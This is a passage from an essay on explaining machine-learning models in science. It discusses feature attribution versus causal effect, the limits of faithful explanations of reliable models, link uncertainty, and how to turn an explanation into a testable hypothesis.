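The same calculation also works for the suppressor, x₂. Among cases with x₂ = 2, the average prediction is the average of z, which is 0 for every value of x₂. If she instead set x₂ to 2 in every case and left x₁ alone, the average prediction would be −2, which describes the model rather than the relationship between x₂ and z.

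This approach also avoids one consequence of the Rashomon effect. When two chemical fragments always occur together, the models 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ − x₂ have very different attributions, but all three have an average prediction of 2 for compounds with the first fragment. Freiesleben and colleagues require this kind of stability, in that a small difference between the model and the best possible one must lead to only a small difference in the answer.

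The answers are valid only under certain conditions:

- The cases must be independent and come from the same population as the one in question.
- The best possible model, together with knowledge of how the features are distributed, must be enough to answer the question.
- There must be enough data to estimate that distribution.
- The model must be close to the best possible one.

The last two conditions lead to two kinds of error, which Freiesleben and colleagues express as confidence intervals. In the school data, the intervals are narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 and wide outside that range, where there are few students. Most of the uncertainty comes from the model. The intervals that include this uncertainty assume that the training procedure is right on average over many possible datasets, and nobody can test that assumption. If every trained network makes the same mistake,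 the interval can be narrow and still miss the true value.

The researcher hardly needs the network for a question about a single feature, because she could average the actual mathematics grades of students with each Portuguese grade. A model is more useful when the question involves several features and few students share the same combination, but its errors are then also harder to check.

### Attribution and causal effect

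Even a correct answer about the data shows only an association. Suppose doctors give a drug only to the sickest patients. Of the treated patients, 30% die, but 60% would have died without the drug. Of the untreated patients, who were less sick, 10% die. A model whose only input is whether a patient got the drug should predict a 30% risk of death with it and a 10% risk without it. Relative to the untreated baseline, the drug's attribution is +20 percentage points, but its effect on the treated patients is −30 points. The model predicts as well as it can from its input and the attribution is exact, but a doctor who acted on the attribution would withhold a drug that halves the sickest patients' risk of death.

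Adding the severity of the illness as a feature helps only if some very ill patients didn't get the drug. Adding other features can make the problem worse. If the drug works by lowering fever and the features include each patient's temperature after treatment, the model's predictions may depend entirely on the temperature and not at all on the drug.

Models also use the effects of what they predict. A symptom can be the best predictor of a disease, but suppressing the symptom won't cure the disease. Similarly, a counterfactual explanation may correctly identify the smallest change that would make the model predict "healthy", but making that change may not make the patient healthy. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Karimi and colleagues showing that, in general, recommending such changes requires complete knowledge of the causal relationships, which observational data alone can't provide.

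Scientists can give an attribution a causal meaning by using evidence or assumptions from outside the model. If doctors assign a drug by tossing a coin, the treated and untreated patients are equally ill on average, and the difference between the model's predictions with and without the drug estimates its average effect. Without an experiment, scientists have to assume that they have measured every common cause of the treatment and the outcome, and that none of the features is a consequence of the treatment. The explanation method can't check either assumption.

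### Reliable models with faithful explanations

One might still hope that these problems would disappear with a good enough model and a good enough explanation. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that they wouldn't. A scientist relies on two links:

phenomenon ← model ← explanation

She checks the first link by comparing the model's predictions with what happens, which tests the model's *reliability*. She checks the second by comparing the explanation with the model, which tests the explanation's faithfulness. Neither comparison shows whether the model arrives at its predictions in the same way as the phenomenon produces its outcomes. Oh and Jin support this with three cases.

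The COVID-19 models that relied on markers in X-rays are the easiest case to judge, because they did much worse on images from other hospitals. The explanations faithfully showed that the models used the markers, but they couldn't show that the markers were irrelevant to the disease, which radiologists had to recognize from their own knowledge.

The problem is harder when the shortcut works at every hospital. If sick patients were always positioned differently for their X-rays, a model that uses the position and one that uses the signs of disease would make the same predictions for every patient. Researchers couldn't distinguish the two models by collecting more data of the same kind. They could do it by X-raying a single sick patient in the position used for healthy ones, but someone would have to think of that test.

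Finally, suppose a model is right for every possible input and uses no misleading features. A simple example is a plant that grows 1 mm on the first day, 2 mm on the second, and so on. After n days, its height is

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

One model adds up the daily growth, and another calculates n(n + 1)/2. Both are always correct. A faithful explanation of the second model reports this formula, but nothing in the plant performs the calculation. A botanist who had only the second model and its explanation would have as much reason to believe that the plant performs it as a botanist with only the first model would have to believe in daily growth. Oh and Jin conclude that a model's accuracy and a faithful explanation of it can't justify either belief.

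The argument is convincing for internal mechanisms, but it goes too far when Oh and Jin also apply it to counterfactual claims about the phenomenon. If a model predicts correctly for every input, including those that scientists set by experiment, it also predicts correctly what happens when they change an input. A faithful account of how its output responds to fertiliser would then also be true of the plant. Oh and Jin could reply that knowing which inputs came from experiments is outside knowledge. That is fair, but then whether a faithful explanation supports counterfactual claims about the phenomenon depends on how scientists tested the model's reliability.

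Predictive success can also be evidence that a model has captured how nature works, even if it isn't proof. According to the *no miracles argument*, the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, argue that a version of it applies to systems such as AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure. Their view is plausible when a model succeeds under conditions very different from its training. If a model with the right structure has a 90% chance of passing such a test and one with the wrong structure has a 30% chance, a pass triples the odds in favour of the right structure. But a rival model that makes the same predictions has the same chance of passing, so a pass doesn't change the odds between the two. Shortcuts can also explain a great deal of success,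 so success wouldn't be a miracle even for a model with the wrong structure.

Reliabilists, such as the philosopher Juan Durán, hold that a belief can be justified because it comes from a reliable process. Oh and Jin accept this for a model's predictions but not for claims about mechanisms. A reliabilist could answer that the whole procedure, from training a model to proposing a mechanism, might be reliable. If laboratory tests had confirmed 90 of the last 100 mechanisms proposed this way, biologists would have good reason to believe the next one. This answer seems right, and it means scientists could settle the dispute by counting how many of the proposed mechanisms are confirmed. So far, they have tested too few to do so.

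Another response is to build causal knowledge into the model. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) proposes that design constraints based on theory can justify treating a network as a representation of its target. Oh and Jin reply that any structure built in this way comes from the scientist's assumptions. That is true, but the assumptions can still leave something for the model to learn. In the solar system study, the researchers built in Newton's second and third laws, but the method still had to find how the force depends on mass and distance.

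### How much does it matter that the model is a black box?

If outside evidence connects a model to nature, understanding the model itself may matter less than people think. Sullivan defends this view in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* with an example from outside machine learning. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin with fewer than 30% of its own kind among its neighbours. The board ended up segregated, even though the rule let a coin stay where most of its neighbours were of the other kind.

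Schelling's model gives a *how-possibly* explanation, since it shows that mild preferences could segregate a city. A *how-actually* explanation would also require evidence that such preferences drive people's moves. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence *link uncertainty* and considers it a greater obstacle to understanding than a model's complexity.

Sullivan compares three neural networks that are about equally hard to understand:

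- One recognises melanoma in photographs. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the link is strong.
- One predicts diseases from medical records. It did unexpectedly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, possibly because doctors test for it routinely, which suggests that the network partly predicts doctors' decisions to order tests.
- One predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Its developers took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also used grooming and photographic habits, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

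In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan adds that a model doesn't have to resemble its target. A viewer who knows how to convert the colours can draw the same conclusions about a person from a photograph with inverted colours as from an ordinary one. But scientists may not know the right conversion for a neural network, and they can't get it from the network's accuracy or from a faithful explanation of the network.

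Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, doubt that a strong link is enough. A huge amount of evidence connects AlphaFold2's inputs and outputs to real proteins, but predicting a protein's final shape doesn't explain how it folds. They think XAI can help by showing *what* a model has learned, as distinct from *how* the model works. In particle physics, for example, a network's performance collapsed when researchers removed information about certain physical quantities from the training data. This showed that the network had been using that information, but it didn't show anything about the network's internal calculations. Boge and Mosig say they largely agree with Sullivan's claim if it is about models combined with XAI.

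*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) argues that a model's opacity matters only when scientists present its output as a finding. If the output only guides them towards a hypothesis, they can justify the hypothesis in some other way. One of Duede's examples is the knot theorem, whose proof doesn't mention the network.

Another example is a network that predicted where the aftershocks of large earthquakes would occur. Its AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. The researchers compared its predictions with known physical quantities and found that three measures of stress in the Earth's crust accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Geophysicists had not considered these quantities relevant to aftershocks, and they could now test them without the network. In 2019, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo showed that a logistic regression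 with two parameters predicted the aftershocks equally well. This supports Duede's claim that the finding doesn't depend on the network, but it also suggests that the researchers didn't need deep learning to reach it.

Duede's distinction is sound, though it works best in mathematics, where a proof settles whether a hypothesis is true. In biology, checking one hypothesis can take months, so it matters how often a method's hypotheses are wrong. Many scientists also publish the explanation itself as the result, which makes the black box a problem by Duede's own standard.

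### From an explanation to a test

A referee raised a similar concern about Mengaldo's programme for using XAI in science. Mengaldo says that comparing a model with expert knowledge can yield either nothing new or new knowledge. *Review of "Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science"*, on the European Geosciences Union's preprint service EGUsphere, adds a third outcome, false "knowledge". The referee acknowledges that Mengaldo mentions this risk near the end of the paper, but objects that the paper doesn't explain how to tell true new knowledge from false. The referee argues that experts who interpret a map of the data important to a model learn only why *they* think the model used those data, which is a hypothesis they still have to verify.

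Boge and Mosig describe what such a check requires. The hypothesis has to predict something that its rivals don't. They measure how well a hypothesis H explains a result E with a formula by Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger:

explanatory power = [P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

P(H | E) is the probability of the hypothesis if the result occurs, and P(H | not E) is its probability if the result doesn't occur. The power ranges from −1 to 1.

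Suppose a model accurately predicts where the protein TBP binds to DNA, and its explanation highlights the TATA motif. TBP may recognise the motif itself, or it may prefer a certain overall mix of bases that usually occurs with the motif. If these two hypotheses are equally likely at first, and the model has a 95% chance of success on additional natural sequences under either one, its success leaves them equally likely, so the explanatory power is 0.

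A biologist could instead scramble the order of the bases in the motif, which keeps the mix the same. If binding has a 95% chance of stopping under the first hypothesis and a 5% chance under the rival, the explanatory power is 0.9. If binding stops, the probability that TBP recognises the motif rises from 50% to 95%. If binding continues, that probability falls to 5%, even if the explanation was perfectly faithful to the model.
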